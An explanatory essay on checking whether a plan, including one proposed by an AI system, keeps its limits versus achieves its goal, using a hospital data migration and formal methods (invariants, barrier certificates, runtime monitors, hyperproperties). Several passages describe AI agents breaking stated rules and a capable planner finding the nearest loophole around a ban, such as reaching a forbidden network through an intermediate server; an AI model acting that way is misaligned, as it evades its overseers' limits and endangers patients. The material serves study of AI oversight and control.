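# Checking That a Plan Avoids Harm and Checking That It Succeeds

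## Two different questions about a plan

Plan checking means examining a proposed course of action before anyone carries it out. Engineers have long done this for aircraft and chemical plants, and researchers now do it for robots and software agents that get their plans from AI models. Someone approving a plan can ask whether it will work and whether it will stay within its limits, such as avoiding irreversible actions, keeping to a budget, or not contacting certain named systems. The answers can differ because a plan can reach its goal by forbidden means or follow every rule without achieving anything.

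Some people hope that checking whether a plan stays within limits is much easier than checking whether it will succeed, and that a person could do it without foreseeing all of the plan's effects. If they are right, people could approve plans they do not fully understand and still rule out certain kinds of disaster.

Suppose a hospital wants to move its patient records to a new data centre. An AI system submits a 40-step plan, and an IT manager must approve or reject it. The plan may spend at most $200,000, may not delete any record without a verified copy, and may not connect to the medical-device network, which links the infusion pumps and bedside monitors. The deletion rule is the hospital's version of "no irreversible action", since nobody can restore a deleted record that has no copy.

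A plan is a written sequence of actions that someone submits for approval before acting on it. It may include branches, such as "copy the radiology archive; if the comparison with the original fails, copy it again." The AI system that proposes the plan is the planner and the manager is the checker, though a person or a program can fill either role. A limit is a requirement that the plan not do something, or not do it beyond a certain amount.

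A run is one complete course of events that could follow from carrying out the plan. The 40-step plan has many possible runs. In one, every file copies cleanly on the first weekend. In another, the link drops at step 19 and the contractor bills for extra days. If the first run costs $170,000 and the second $230,000, the plan breaks its spending limit, at least if the hospital meant the limit to hold in every run.

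The specification is the exact statement of a limit or goal against which the checker compares the plan. "At most $200,000" is not yet a specification, because it leaves open whether staff overtime counts, or a support contract that falls due next year. The world model is the description of how the world responds to actions. To check the three limits, the manager needs a price for each step, a list of the commands that destroy data and a map of what connects to the device network. To check that the migration will work, she needs to know far more, such as how the new database handles twenty-year-old file formats, whether the link can carry the load and whether doctors will find their scans on Monday morning. This difference in size is much of the reason for checking limits separately. Either check can go wrong. When checking limits, a false alarm rejects a plan that keeps them, and a missed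 violation approves one that breaks them.

### Where the answers come apart

*SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a method for training small robot planners, defines the two questions formally. A plan is a finite list of actions, a₁ to a_T. If each action's preconditions hold when it is taken, the plan produces a sequence of states, s₀, s₁, …, s_T. The plan achieves its goal if the last state, s_T, satisfies the goal condition, and it is safe if the whole sequence satisfies the constraints. In one test domain, a robot must tighten some nuts, and a constraint requires it to tighten nut 1 before nut 2. A robot that tightens them in the wrong order still reaches the goal state, so checking only that state would not reveal the violation.

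In related work from an overlapping team, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SafeInferCom*, use a checker with three verdicts: unsafe, safe but short of the goal, and valid. The middle verdict is the interesting one, since it marks plans that pass on limits and fail on success. (The word "unsafe" needs some care here. In their standard benchmarks it mostly means that the robot could not carry out an action at all, for instance because it has not yet picked up the thing it is supposed to put down.)

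*Soteria* (2026) gives some idea of how large that middle group can be. It combines a formal check of an AI agent's plan with a monitor that enforces the rules while the agent works. Its evaluation uses airline customer-service tasks. With unverified plans, an agent running on GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 44% of tasks and committed 13 rule violations, while one running on a Gemini model succeeded on 32% and committed 27. Verifying the plans alone cut violations only to 10 and 24. With the full system, including the monitor, violations fell to zero for both models, and success rates were 60% and 62%. So in roughly four tasks in ten, the agent followed every stated rule but failed to do the job.

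Those figures also show that checking a plan is different from checking the run that follows it. Verifying the plan removed only a few of the violations, and monitoring the agent as it acted removed the rest. Even telling whether an agent has kept to its plan can be hard. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) had two people independently judge whether the actions in 100 recorded runs of AI agents in a simulated household preserved the structure of the agent's declared plan. Their agreement was weak, with a κ of 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the checker in the hospital approves 40 steps and the system carries out 46, somebody has to decide whether the system followed the approved plan.

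The distinction between goals and limits is much older than language models. Nancy Leveson, who studies accidents at MIT, makes it central in *Engineering a Safer World*. She separates requirements, which come from the mission, from constraints, which define the acceptable ways of pursuing it. A chemical plant exists to make chemicals, and not poisoning the neighbours is a constraint on how it does so. A plant can make chemicals reliably while leaking toxins. She also observes that building nothing may be the surest way to satisfy such constraints.

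An empty plan keeps all three of the hospital's limits because it spends nothing, deletes nothing and connects to nothing. This works only because all three limits are prohibitions. One of the safety constraints in *SLoSa* requires the robot to visit a checkpoint at some time, and a robot that stands still breaks it. Theorists make a similar distinction between safety properties, whose violation shows at a definite point in a run, and liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. People who write rules in ordinary language rarely separate the two so neatly. In Leveson's example, an automated train door must not open unless the train has stopped at a platform, but it must open anywhere in an emergency. Both rules are meant to protect passengers, but no plan can follow both if the train is in a burning tunnel.

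### Keeping every limit and still doing damage

Now suppose the manager finds that the 40 steps respect all three limits. The plan costs at most $180,000, every deletion follows a verified copy, and no step goes near the device network. But the plan also copies the largest archive at ten on a Tuesday morning, over the link that the wards use, so nurses wait minutes for each medication list. It also gives the new data centre's support staff read access to every file. These are side effects, changes that the plan causes but that aren't part of its goal, and no stated limit covers either one. The manager has shown that the plan breaks no stated limit, but not that it does no harm.

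Leveson's book describes a case of the same kind. As NASA's Mars Polar Lander descended, its legs unfolded and produced spurious signals, which engineers had expected. But the onboard software was required to treat such signals as a sign of touchdown, so it shut off the descent engines and the craft crashed. The legs and the software each met their requirements, but the designers had not accounted for how the two would interact. Checking a plan line by line can lead to the same mistake, because each of the 40 steps can be acceptable when the sequence is not. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes a partial remedy, a separate verification agent that looks for hazards that arise when individually acceptable steps are combined. This agent also judges plans against a set of rules, which a person or another system has to supply.

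Xu and colleagues acknowledge in *SafeInferCom* that their guarantee covers only what is in the specification and model that the checker receives. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robot manipulation, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) find the same limit in formal plan checking across their field. A plan can pass a check that relies on out-of-date perception or an incomplete vocabulary for describing the scene. They also describe vacuous satisfaction, where a rule of the form "if this happens, do that" holds only because "this" never happens. This could easily happen to the hospital, because the rule "Whenever the plan issues a delete command, a verified copy must exist" holds for a plan that issues no delete commands and reformats the old disks instead.

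Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a reason to expect a planner that optimises hard to cause many unlisted harms, not just a few by accident. In their model the world has L attributes, and people want more of each. The machine's objective includes only J of them, with J smaller than L, and all the attributes compete for the same limited resources. Their first theorem says that if the optimisation settles at some final state, every attribute left out of the objective is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective and score higher, so it would not have finished optimising.

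By this argument, the hospital's limits protect only the quantities they name. If the plan is scored on speed, and slower medication lists would make the migration faster, the planner will make nurses wait longer unless a limit covers their waiting time. But the theorem assumes that optimisation runs to the end and that everything trades off against everything else. A planner that stops at the first adequate plan may never get near that extreme. The theorem shows the direction of the pressure but not how strong it will be in a real migration.

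### When the planner is more capable than the checker

If the planner is weak, the manager can rely on her own judgement. She knows roughly how a migration goes, so a bad plan will probably look bad to her or fail in a trial copy. She loses that safeguard when the planner is much better at the work than she is. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study this problem with a formal model in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They contrast objectives that score an agent on outcomes, which they call consequentialist, with objectives that score its actions directly. Scoring outcomes lets a designer reward a machine for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. But the designer's objective only approximates what people want, and a sufficiently capable agent will search a vast space of strategies for whatever scores best on the approximation. Under the conditions of their model,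 specifying a safe objective would take a prohibitive amount of information, while random or simple behaviour does no great harm. In their example of a coding agent at an electricity company, an incompetent agent would lack the skill to cause a catastrophe, because it would struggle to get a single change accepted into the code that runs the grid.

The best reason to care about limits as a separate question is that the manager can check them even when she has no way to tell whether an ingenious 40-step plan will work, or what else it will do. She can add up the prices, look for deletions and see which machines the plan connects to. The results of Marklund and colleagues concern fixed objectives over outcomes, not lists of limits, so they do not show that such checks are enough.

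A planner can use the same ingenuity to get around its limits. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, argues that when designers forbid one bad method, a system searching for ways to reach its goal will tend to find the closest method the ban does not cover. For example, a system forbidden to make people happy with heroin will tend to find another drug. For this to happen, the system must choose actions by their consequences, it must lack a complete account of what people value, and the domain must be so rich that nobody can list every method close to the forbidden one. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square leaves no loophole because the board has only nine squares and anyone can check them all. A hospital network is too complex for that, so a planner barred from the device network might route traffic through a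 nurse-call server connected to both that network and the one it is allowed to use.

The entry suggests listing what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. "Connect only to these six machines" excludes the nurse-call server even if nobody thought of it. The drawback is that the hospital will sometimes reject a harmless plan that needs a seventh machine. The entry supports its argument with reasoning and an analogy to firms that keep to the letter of a new law, but it reports no experiments.

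A capable planner may also be good at explaining its plans. The system in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* has its planner write an account of how the plan avoids each harm, but withholds that account from the judge so that the verdict depends only on the plan. The manager could easily adopt the same rule, although she may badly want the explanation when she barely understands the plan.

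### Yudkowsky's statement of the problem

In *Safe plan identification and verification*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers a hypothetical "Task AGI", a machine with general intelligence that carries out orders of limited scope. He asks how people could convey a task to the machine, through examples, instructions and answers to its queries, so that it can identify outcomes in which the task is done, it can generate an acceptable plan for reaching some of those outcomes without bad side effects, and "the user can verify that the resulting plan is actually okay" by asking further questions.

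In the hospital, identifying the outcome means aiming for records that doctors can use, not a progress bar that reads 100%. The requirement about side effects covers the slow medication lists as well as the three written limits. The manager does the verification, and Yudkowsky requires her to come to know that the plan is okay, not just that it breaks no listed rule. His statement therefore combines the questions of whether the plan avoids harm and whether it succeeds, which a limit check would separate.

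His stock example shows why he did not expect a short list to be enough. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes asking a machine to just paint all cars pink. The goal is simple, but the word "just" is difficult because it has to rule out painting everything that might possibly be a car, using a cheaper poisonous paint, and releasing self-replicating machines that carry on after the last car is done. Some of the entry's other requirements do look like checkable limits. For instance, the machine should acquire no resources beyond what the painting needs, and it should have an abort button that also stops anything the machine has set going.

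Yudkowsky hoped for something between a list of prohibitions and a full account of harm. In an exchange with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, preserved in Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, he suggested that a machine could avoid needless effects of every kind and report any large effects it expects, an idea called "low impact". He thought this would be a lot easier to specify than "do no harm", but Christiano doubted that it was easier at all. Eric Drexler's open agency model, in which people choose among plans that some AI systems propose and others assess, relies similarly on human approval.

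Safety engineers have some grounds for optimism about limits. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, concede that nobody can usually predict every way a complex system will fail, but maintain that careful analysis can still prevent whole classes of accident. Shipbuilders provide lifeboats without listing all the causes of sinking. A spending cap may work the same way if the payment system refuses any payment that would take the total above $200,000, whatever the reason for it. A ban on irreversible actions looks harder to apply, because someone first has to know which actions are irreversible. Two questions need evidence. The first is whether limits like the hospital's can still be checked when nobody can predict the plan's full consequences. The second is whether the people who write the limits can state them correctly, so that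 "verified copy" in the specification means what the hospital thought it meant.

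## What proofs can show about limits and goals

Whether anyone can check a limit without foreseeing all of a plan's consequences is partly a mathematical question, and computer scientists answered much of it decades ago for ordinary programs. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Leslie Lamport (2024) recalls that in 1973 he began writing algorithms for several processes running at once, and quickly learned how easy it was to get them wrong. Such processes can interleave their steps in too many orders to test them all. The hospital's manager has the same problem. If each of the 40 steps can go one of two ways, the plan has 2⁴⁰ possible runs, about a trillion.

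### Safety and liveness

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) introduced the distinction between safety and liveness properties to split proofs of program correctness into two parts. One liveness property is that a program eventually stops when given correct input. One safety property is that it never stops with a wrong answer, which holds even if the program runs forever.

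In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) define a run as an infinite sequence of states, σ = s₀s₁s₂…. If the program stops, its last state repeats forever. A property P is a set of runs, and a program has the property if all of its runs belong to that set.

- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has at least one continuation that belongs to P.

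The same definitions apply to plans. The hospital's spending limit is a safety property, because once payments pass $200,000, no later event can undo the breach. "Doctors will eventually be able to open their scans" is a liveness property. If the scans are missing on Monday, they may still appear on Tuesday or any later day, so no finite period of failure can prove the statement false.

Many requirements combine a limit with a goal, such as "finish the migration without ever overspending". Alpern and Schneider prove that every property of runs is the intersection of one safety property and one liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but the construction behind it doesn't need any. For any property P, a finite beginning of a run is hopeless if no continuation of it belongs to P. The safety property S contains every run that has no hopeless beginning. The liveness property L contains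 every run that either belongs to P or has a hopeless beginning.

S is a safety property, because any run outside S has a hopeless beginning, and every continuation of that beginning is also outside S. L is a liveness property, because every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If the beginning is hopeless, all its continuations are in L; otherwise, some continuation is in P, and therefore in L. A run in both S and L has no hopeless beginning, so it must be in P. Every run in P is also in both S and L, so P consists of exactly the runs in both.

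For the hospital, a beginning is hopeless if the plan has already overspent. It is also hopeless if somebody has wiped the only copy of an archive, provided the manager leaves out runs in which deleted files come back by themselves. So even the bare goal "doctors will eventually be able to open their scans" contains an unwritten ban on destroying what the goal depends on. The manager can check for violations of that ban without knowing whether the plan will succeed.

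Alpern and Schneider also prove that any property is the intersection of two liveness properties, as long as the world has at least two states, so dividing a property into safety and liveness parts is not the only option. That division matters because the two parts need different kinds of proof.

### Doing nothing, and missing a deadline

The manager needs no world model to see that an empty plan keeps every limit that only forbids actions, such as "The plan must not delete a record without a verified copy." This isn't true of limits on the state of the world. For example, an empty plan may not keep the limit "No record may be lost," because an old disk can fail even if no one does anything.

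A requirement that something happen by a deadline is a safety property, not a liveness property, because a finite record of events is enough to show whether it has been met or permanently violated. For example, if the hospital wants the scans by 7:00 on Monday morning, then at 7:00 either the doctors can open them or the plan has failed for good.

A requirement can also be worded negatively without being a safety property. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider considers the requirement that no user wait forever for a resource. It is not a safety property, because a user who has waited a year may still get access tomorrow. If the requirement sets a maximum waiting time, it becomes a safety property.

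Adding a deadline does not make success easier to prove in advance. If anything, it makes the proof harder, because the manager must show how long each step can take as well as that the work will get done. The useful distinction for her is between safety properties that a planner can satisfy by refraining from action, such as a spending cap, and those that require action, such as a deadline, which an empty plan always misses.

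### Proving a limit with a crude model

Suppose the hospital's payment system refuses any charge that would take the cost of a single step above $5,000. The manager knows about this limit but doesn't know any prices, including the contractor's. She also doesn't know how often the link drops or whether the copying software works.

The manager can still build a crude world model in which each step costs between nothing and $5,000 and everything else is possible. This model is over-approximate, meaning that it allows everything that can really happen and a great deal that can't. Suppose R is the set of real runs of the plan, M is the set of runs the model allows, and K is the set of runs that keep to the spending limit. Every run in R is also in M, because the model is over-approximate. Every run in M is in K, because 40 steps at no more than $5,000 each cost no more than $200,000. Therefore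 every run in R is in K, which proves that the plan keeps to the limit. The manager doesn't need to know which run will happen, or even which runs are possible, to prove this.

The same argument would prove success if every run in M reached the goal, since every real run is in M. But M contains every run that nobody has excluded, including runs in which all 40 steps fail. Finding one run in M that succeeds doesn't prove success either, because M also contains runs that can't really happen. To prove success, the manager has to exclude the failing runs from M, and each exclusion commits her to a claim about the world, such as that the link can carry the load or that the new database can read twenty-year-old files. A crude model can be enough to prove a limit, but the cruder it is, the less she can use it to prove about success.

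Lamport's 1977 paper has a small example of the same thing. His proof that the processes never do anything forbidden allows even schedules in which the computer runs only one process, forever. To prove that the processes eventually get their work done, he has to rule those schedules out.

If the manager can't prove that the plan will succeed, she might estimate its chance of success. Suppose each of the 40 steps works with probability 0.98, independently of the others. Then all 40 work with probability 0.98⁴⁰, or about 0.45, so the plan is more likely to fail than succeed even though each step looks reliable. For a 95% chance of success overall, each step would have to work about 99.87% of the time, or fail about once in 780 attempts.

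The 0.45 figure also assumes that the steps fail independently, which the manager has no particular reason to believe. If she assumes only the 0.98 for each step, the chance that everything works could be anywhere from 0.20, if no two steps ever fail together, to 0.98, if they always fail together. The spending bound doesn't depend on the 0.98 or on how the failures are related.

A change that makes the plan more likely to succeed can also raise the most it could cost. Suppose the plan allows one retry for each step and the retries are independent of the first attempts. Each step then fails with probability 0.0004, and the chance that all 40 work rises to about 0.98. But if the $5,000 cap applies to each attempt, the plan's maximum cost rises to $400,000, and the manager can no longer prove that it stays within its limit.

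### Invariants

Adding up 40 caps is easy because the plan is a straight list. Plans with loops, branches or several agents need a more general method, and Lamport's paper describes one that uses invariants. An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted action preserves. If the manager can check that both are true, the condition holds throughout every run, and she doesn't have to list the runs.

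In Lamport's example, a producer process puts messages into a buffer that can hold b of them, and a consumer process takes them out. He wants to show that the producer never writes to a full buffer and the consumer never reads from an empty one. If n is the number of messages in the buffer, the condition is 0 ≤ n ≤ b. It is true at the start, when n = 0. He then shows that each step keeps it true, because the producer adds a message only after checking for room and the consumer takes one only after checking that the buffer isn't empty.

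The limit itself is often too weak to serve as the invariant. "Total spending is at most $200,000" holds at the start of the migration, but a permitted $5,000 step would break it if the hospital had already spent $198,000. The proof needs a stronger condition, that after k steps the total is at most $5,000 × k. This holds when k is 0, every step preserves it, and at k = 40 it gives the limit. Computer scientists now call such a condition an inductive invariant. As Lamport explains, any step from any state that satisfies it must lead to another state that satisfies it, including states that no run ever reaches. The method therefore works without predicting where the plan will go.

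Some limits depend on the past. A deletion is allowed only if someone verified a copy earlier, and the disks don't show whether that happened. Lamport's 1977 paper also covers this case. Any safety property becomes an invariant once the prover adds extra variables to the state description. The manager gives each record a flag that the system sets when a copy of that record passes the comparison, and her invariant is that every deleted record has its flag set.

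But she also has to consider what else can make changes. After showing that each process keeps its own conditions, Lamport checks that no step by one process can falsify a condition that another relies on. In the hospital, an old clean-up script might purge copies after thirty days. The migration plan could then follow its deletion rule while the script destroys the only remaining copy, and checking only the plan's own steps would not reveal the problem.

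An invariant isn't enough to prove that a plan reaches its goal. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) shows that, for every property that a certain kind of finite automaton can recognise, proofs of safety need only invariance arguments, but proofs of liveness also need a well-foundedness argument. That argument uses a quantity that falls as the program works towards its goal and cannot keep falling forever. For the migration, the obvious quantity is the number of archives not yet copied. It falls each time a copy succeeds and stays the same each time one fails, so the proof works only if the manager can show that the link won't keep failing.

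Programs can find many invariants automatically. Patrick Cousot and Radhia Cousot gave the general theory of this in 1977 under the name abstract interpretation. The analysis carries out the plan on descriptions of states instead of on actual states. A simple version replaces every number with a range. The total starts at $0, and after one step it lies between $0 and $5,000. Where the plan branches, the analysis uses a range wide enough to cover both branches. If a loop keeps raising the upper end, the analysis jumps to "no upper limit" so that it can finish. This is correct for a step such as "copy the archive until the comparison succeeds", with a charge for each attempt, because nothing in the plan limits the total. If the planner changes the step to "try at most three times", the analysis can return an upper limit of $15,000.

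### Barrier certificates

Physical systems change continuously, so there is no list of steps to check one by one. Suppose the copying heats the old server room, and the hospital adds a limit that the temperature must stay below 30°C. The temperature depends on the load, the weather and how often somebody props the door open, none of which the manager can predict.

Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, dealt with this kind of problem in 2004. They describe the system by an equation dx/dt = f(x, d), in which x is the state and d stands for disturbances, such as the weather, that may take any value within a known range. A barrier certificate is a smooth function B of the state that meets three conditions:

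- B(x) ≤ 0 at every state where the system can start.
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
- B never rises as the system moves, so that (∂B/∂x) f(x, d) ≤ 0 for every state x and every disturbance d.

If such a function exists, B starts at or below zero and never increases. Since B is positive in every unsafe state, the system never reaches one.

For the server room, suppose the manager knows that the room starts at 26°C or below, and that the cooling system can lower the temperature whenever it is above 26°C, whatever the load. She can define B(T) as 0 for temperatures up to 26°C and (T − 26)² above that. B starts at 0 and can't rise, because the room is cooling whenever B is positive. B would be 16 at 30°C, so the room never gets that hot. This proof relies on one fact about the cooling system and doesn't require a temperature forecast.

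This method is most like the Lyapunov function, which engineers use to prove that a system settles at a target. To prove that the room settles at 22°C, the manager needs a function that is zero at 22°C, positive at every other temperature, and strictly falling over time except at the target. Prajna and Jadbabaie point out that neither method requires anyone to compute the path the system takes. But proving success requires more knowledge of the system. A barrier certificate only has to show that things don't get worse, so it could cover a room that sits at 25°C all week, within the limit but never at the target. A Lyapunov function for reaching the target has to show that things keep getting better, so the manager would need to know that, under every load, the room cools whenever it is above 22°C and warms whenever it is below.

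Prajna and Jadbabaie concede that finding a barrier certificate is generally hard, and that even confirming a proposed one is hard. When polynomials describe the system and its starting and unsafe states, a computer can search for a polynomial certificate B using semidefinite programming, a standard kind of optimisation. For polynomials of fixed degree, the computation grows manageably with the number of variables. A failed search doesn't show that the system is unsafe, because the system may be safe and have a certificate that the search didn't cover. For systems that behave partly at random, *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* extends the method to give an upper bound on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state.

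The third condition above comes from the more cautious of their two versions. Their main theorem requires it only where B = 0, and is false as stated. Suppose x starts at −1 and grows at dx/dt = 1, the unsafe states are those with x ≥ 1, and B = x³. B is negative at the start and positive in the unsafe region, and its rate of change, 3x², is zero at x = 0, so all the conditions hold. Yet x reaches 1 after two units of time. The cautious version, which tests every state, rules this B out because it rises everywhere except at x = 0. A checker who uses a proof method therefore relies on its theorems as well as on the world model.

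### False alarms and gaps in the model

Suppose the hospital lowers its spending limit to $180,000. The manager's argument still gives a bound of $200,000, so she can't approve the plan. But the migration would have cost $120,000, an average of $3,000 per step, so she has rejected a plan that would have stayed $60,000 under the limit.

Crude models can produce such false alarms when the caps are much higher than the real prices, as here. The model may also omit connections between steps. Suppose step 3 uses either a contractor for $5,000 or the hospital's own staff for $1,000, and step 9 always uses whichever option step 3 did not. The two steps together cost $6,000 in every run, but an analysis that tracks only the range for each step will add the two maximums and report $10,000.

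The usual fix is to add detail to the model only where it caused the alarm. The manager checks whether the run that seems to break the limit could really occur. If it could not, she adds the reason to the model and tries again. With a limit of $180,000, she doesn't need to know the price of every step. It is enough to have the payment system lower the cap on ten of them to $3,000, since 30 × $5,000 plus 10 × $3,000 is exactly $180,000.

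Schneider shows that ruling out additional runs never breaks a safety property, so a checker who enforces a stricter limit than necessary also enforces the original one. He notes that the extreme case is a policy that allows no runs at all. Such a policy would keep the hospital within budget but would not move its records.

Missed violations are worse, and they come from gaps in the model. The proof assumes that every real run is in M. If staff overtime goes through payroll instead of the payment system, some real runs cost more than the model allows. The proof then fails to show that real spending stays within the $200,000 limit, even though its arithmetic is correct. Effects the model leaves out entirely, such as nurses waiting for medication lists, are never checked.

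Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that AI agents make models harder to obtain. Older planning programs searched within a model in which engineers had already listed the possible actions and their effects. An agent built on a large language model has to decide while it is acting what a tool will do and whether an action is reversible, so nobody has written a list of the actions that an invariant must hold under. Foster is making an argument about the design of computer systems and does not measure how often this causes trouble.

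He also notes that any such agent remains bounded by its permissions and interfaces, which suggests that the manager could build a crude model by assuming the agent will do the worst thing its permissions allow. If the agent has no account on the device network and can't reach any machine that passes traffic to that network, no plan it writes will connect to the infusion pumps. The model then describes the hospital's own access rules, which someone can check without understanding the agent. This will produce many false alarms if the permissions are broad, since an agent that can delete every record fails the deletion rule even if it doesn't intend to delete anything.

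### Limits that a monitor can enforce

A manager who can't prove beforehand that a plan will respect a limit could still have a monitor check the work as it happens and stop it before a violation. Schneider proves that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. Every decision to stop must be based on the finite series of steps taken so far, because the monitor has no access to future steps or to other runs that might have happened. A monitor cannot enforce "the scans eventually arrive", because stopping would never be justified at any particular moment. It also cannot directly enforce a limit that depends on comparing runs, such as a rule that the data centre's support staff can infer nothing about patients.

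A monitor for a simple rule can be very small. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor has two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It switches to the second state when the program first reads a file, and from then on it stops the program at any attempt to send a message. Such monitors can also be combined without redesigning them. If the hospital runs one for the budget and another for network connections, together they enforce both limits.

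A monitor that works by halting the plan can enforce only safety properties, and it cannot enforce all of them. The Monday deadline is a safety property, and a monitor can detect at 7:00 that the plan has missed it, but halting the migration on Sunday night would not deliver the scans. Basin et al. (2012) refine Schneider's account by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time.

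A spending limit can behave like a time limit. Foster describes a cloud-monitoring agent whose costs become visible only after it has exceeded its budget, and he concludes that enforcement has to anticipate spending instead of reacting to it. Suppose the hospital rents transfer servers for $400 an hour and needs five hours to shut them down safely. If a monitor waits until spending reaches the $200,000 limit to begin the shutdown, the final bill will be $202,000. To stay within the limit, it has to begin at $198,000. It therefore needs the hourly rate and the shutdown time, which are a small part of the world model that monitoring seemed to make unnecessary.

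Stopping can also cause harm. If the monitor halts the migration at step 25, the hospital may be left with half its archives in each data centre and no system that can search both. Control engineers face a more serious version of this problem, since switching off a moving car's controller does not make the car safe. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* describes a common arrangement in which a capable but unproven controller runs the system and a simpler, trusted one serves as backup. Barrier certificates identify states from which the trusted controller is sure to recover. At each time step, the monitor conservatively checks whether the capable controller could take the system outside those states before the next check. If so, the trusted controller takes over. The paper reports tests on a water-tank pump and a car controller that obeys stop signs.

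The hospital's trusted fallback is to return to the old data centre. If returning costs at most $30,000 from any point in the migration and each step adds at most $5,000, the monitor can let a step start only when total spending is at or below $165,000. That leaves enough to return without exceeding the $200,000 limit. The hospital can then always get back to working records, as long as nobody has wiped the old disks and returning never costs more than $30,000.

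## Limits that a proof cannot settle, or cannot settle one run at a time

### Two meanings of "no contact"

The hospital's third limit forbids the plan from connecting to the medical-device network, and the manager could mean two things by that. She could mean that no message from the migration may cross the firewall in front of the network (the message rule), or that the migration must not affect the infusion pumps and monitors, even through other machines (the no-effect rule).

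She can check the message rule from the firewall log of a single run. But a plan can satisfy that rule and still disturb the pumps. Suppose the pumps fetch their drug-dose tables from a pharmacy server over the same link that carries the archives. If the migration fills that link on Tuesday morning, the tables arrive late, even though the migration sent nothing across the firewall.

Tuesday's log alone can't show whether the plan broke the no-effect rule. Suppose the tables arrived at 10:08. The plan delayed them by eight minutes if they would otherwise have arrived at 10:00, but it did nothing to the pumps if they would have arrived at 10:08 anyway. To tell which, the manager has to compare Tuesday's run with what would have happened without the plan.

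Security researchers met this problem when they tried to define keeping a secret. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed non-interference, which requires that deleting every command from high-clearance users would not change what low-clearance users observe. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, state this as a requirement on the whole system: for every run t, the system must also have a run t′ with no secret commands and the same publicly visible events. For the hospital, the migration's actions correspond to the secret commands, and events on the device network correspond to the publicly visible events.

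Clarkson and Schneider call such a requirement a hyperproperty. A system whose set of runs is T satisfies an ordinary property P if T ⊆ P. A hyperproperty H is a set of sets of runs, one for each system the policy allows, and the system satisfies H if T ∈ H.

The earlier argument from crude models works only for ordinary properties. A hyperproperty can hold for the model and fail for the real system. In one of Clarkson and Schneider's examples, the model of a program unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. But if the real program always outputs the secret bit, it gives the secret away.

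The same could happen to the manager. Suppose her model allows the dose tables to arrive at any time from 10:00 to 10:10, with or without the migration. In reality, they always arrive at 10:00 without it and 10:08 with it. Although her model allows everything that can really happen, it shows no effect from the migration, so she approves a plan that breaks the no-effect rule.

She can avoid this with a stricter rule, under which any two runs that start alike and receive the same outside events must produce the same events on the device network, whether or not the migration takes place. Two finite runs are now enough to prove a violation, and removing runs can't create one, so crude models are sound again. Clarkson and Schneider call such a requirement 2-safety, or k-safety if it can take up to k runs to show a violation. They prove that any k-safety requirement on a system is equivalent to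 an ordinary safety property of k copies of it running side by side.

The manager can imagine two identical hospitals. One carries out the migration and the other doesn't, but both have the same patients, phone calls and power cuts. Her invariant is that the device networks, and everything that feeds them, are in the same state in both hospitals. A step that fills the shared link breaks the invariant, so she can't complete the proof. If the network staff reserve part of the link for pharmacy traffic, copying an archive no longer affects the pumps, and the step preserves the invariant. She has to know every way the migration could affect the pumps, but she doesn't have to forecast how the migration will go.

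This method doesn't cover every comparison between runs. Suppose the hospital wants the average wait for a medication list, over all possible runs, to stay below one second. No finite collection of slow runs proves a violation, because enough fast runs could still bring the average below one second. The manager can instead check a cap on the longest wait in each run, but she will then reject some plans because of a single long wait.

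### When a step can be any program

Suppose step 23 of the plan is "run the attached script". The manager then has to judge a program, which may run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Any checker that always gives an answer would be wrong about a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, then loops forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "loops".

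Henry Rice generalised the result in 1953. Rice's theorem covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. It states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has that property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, so counting the lines in a script is still easy.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply these ideas to AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021). They ask whether anyone could write a checker that decides, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people. They take an arbitrary program T and build a new one that runs T in isolation and then performs a harmful operation. The new program does harm exactly when T stops, so a perfect harm checker would solve Turing's halting problem. They then use Rice's theorem to argue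 that nobody can decide in general whether a machine is superintelligent. To extend the result from arbitrary programs to a superintelligent machine, they assume that the machine can simulate any other program, that its input can be arbitrarily complex, and that its language contains an explicit operation that harms humans.

The theorem rules out a checker that always reaches a verdict and is right about every program. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) points out that the proof works only for arbitrary programs. The manager may still be able to check a particular script, and she can reject any she can't check.

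The theorem does not apply to a finite plan that uses only a fixed list of actions with known effects. Such a plan has a finite number of branches, and each branch ends, so a checker could in principle go through all of them. The construction in the proof also fails, because no action on the list means "run T and wait for it to stop". But if the hospital adds "run the attached script" to the list, the construction works again.

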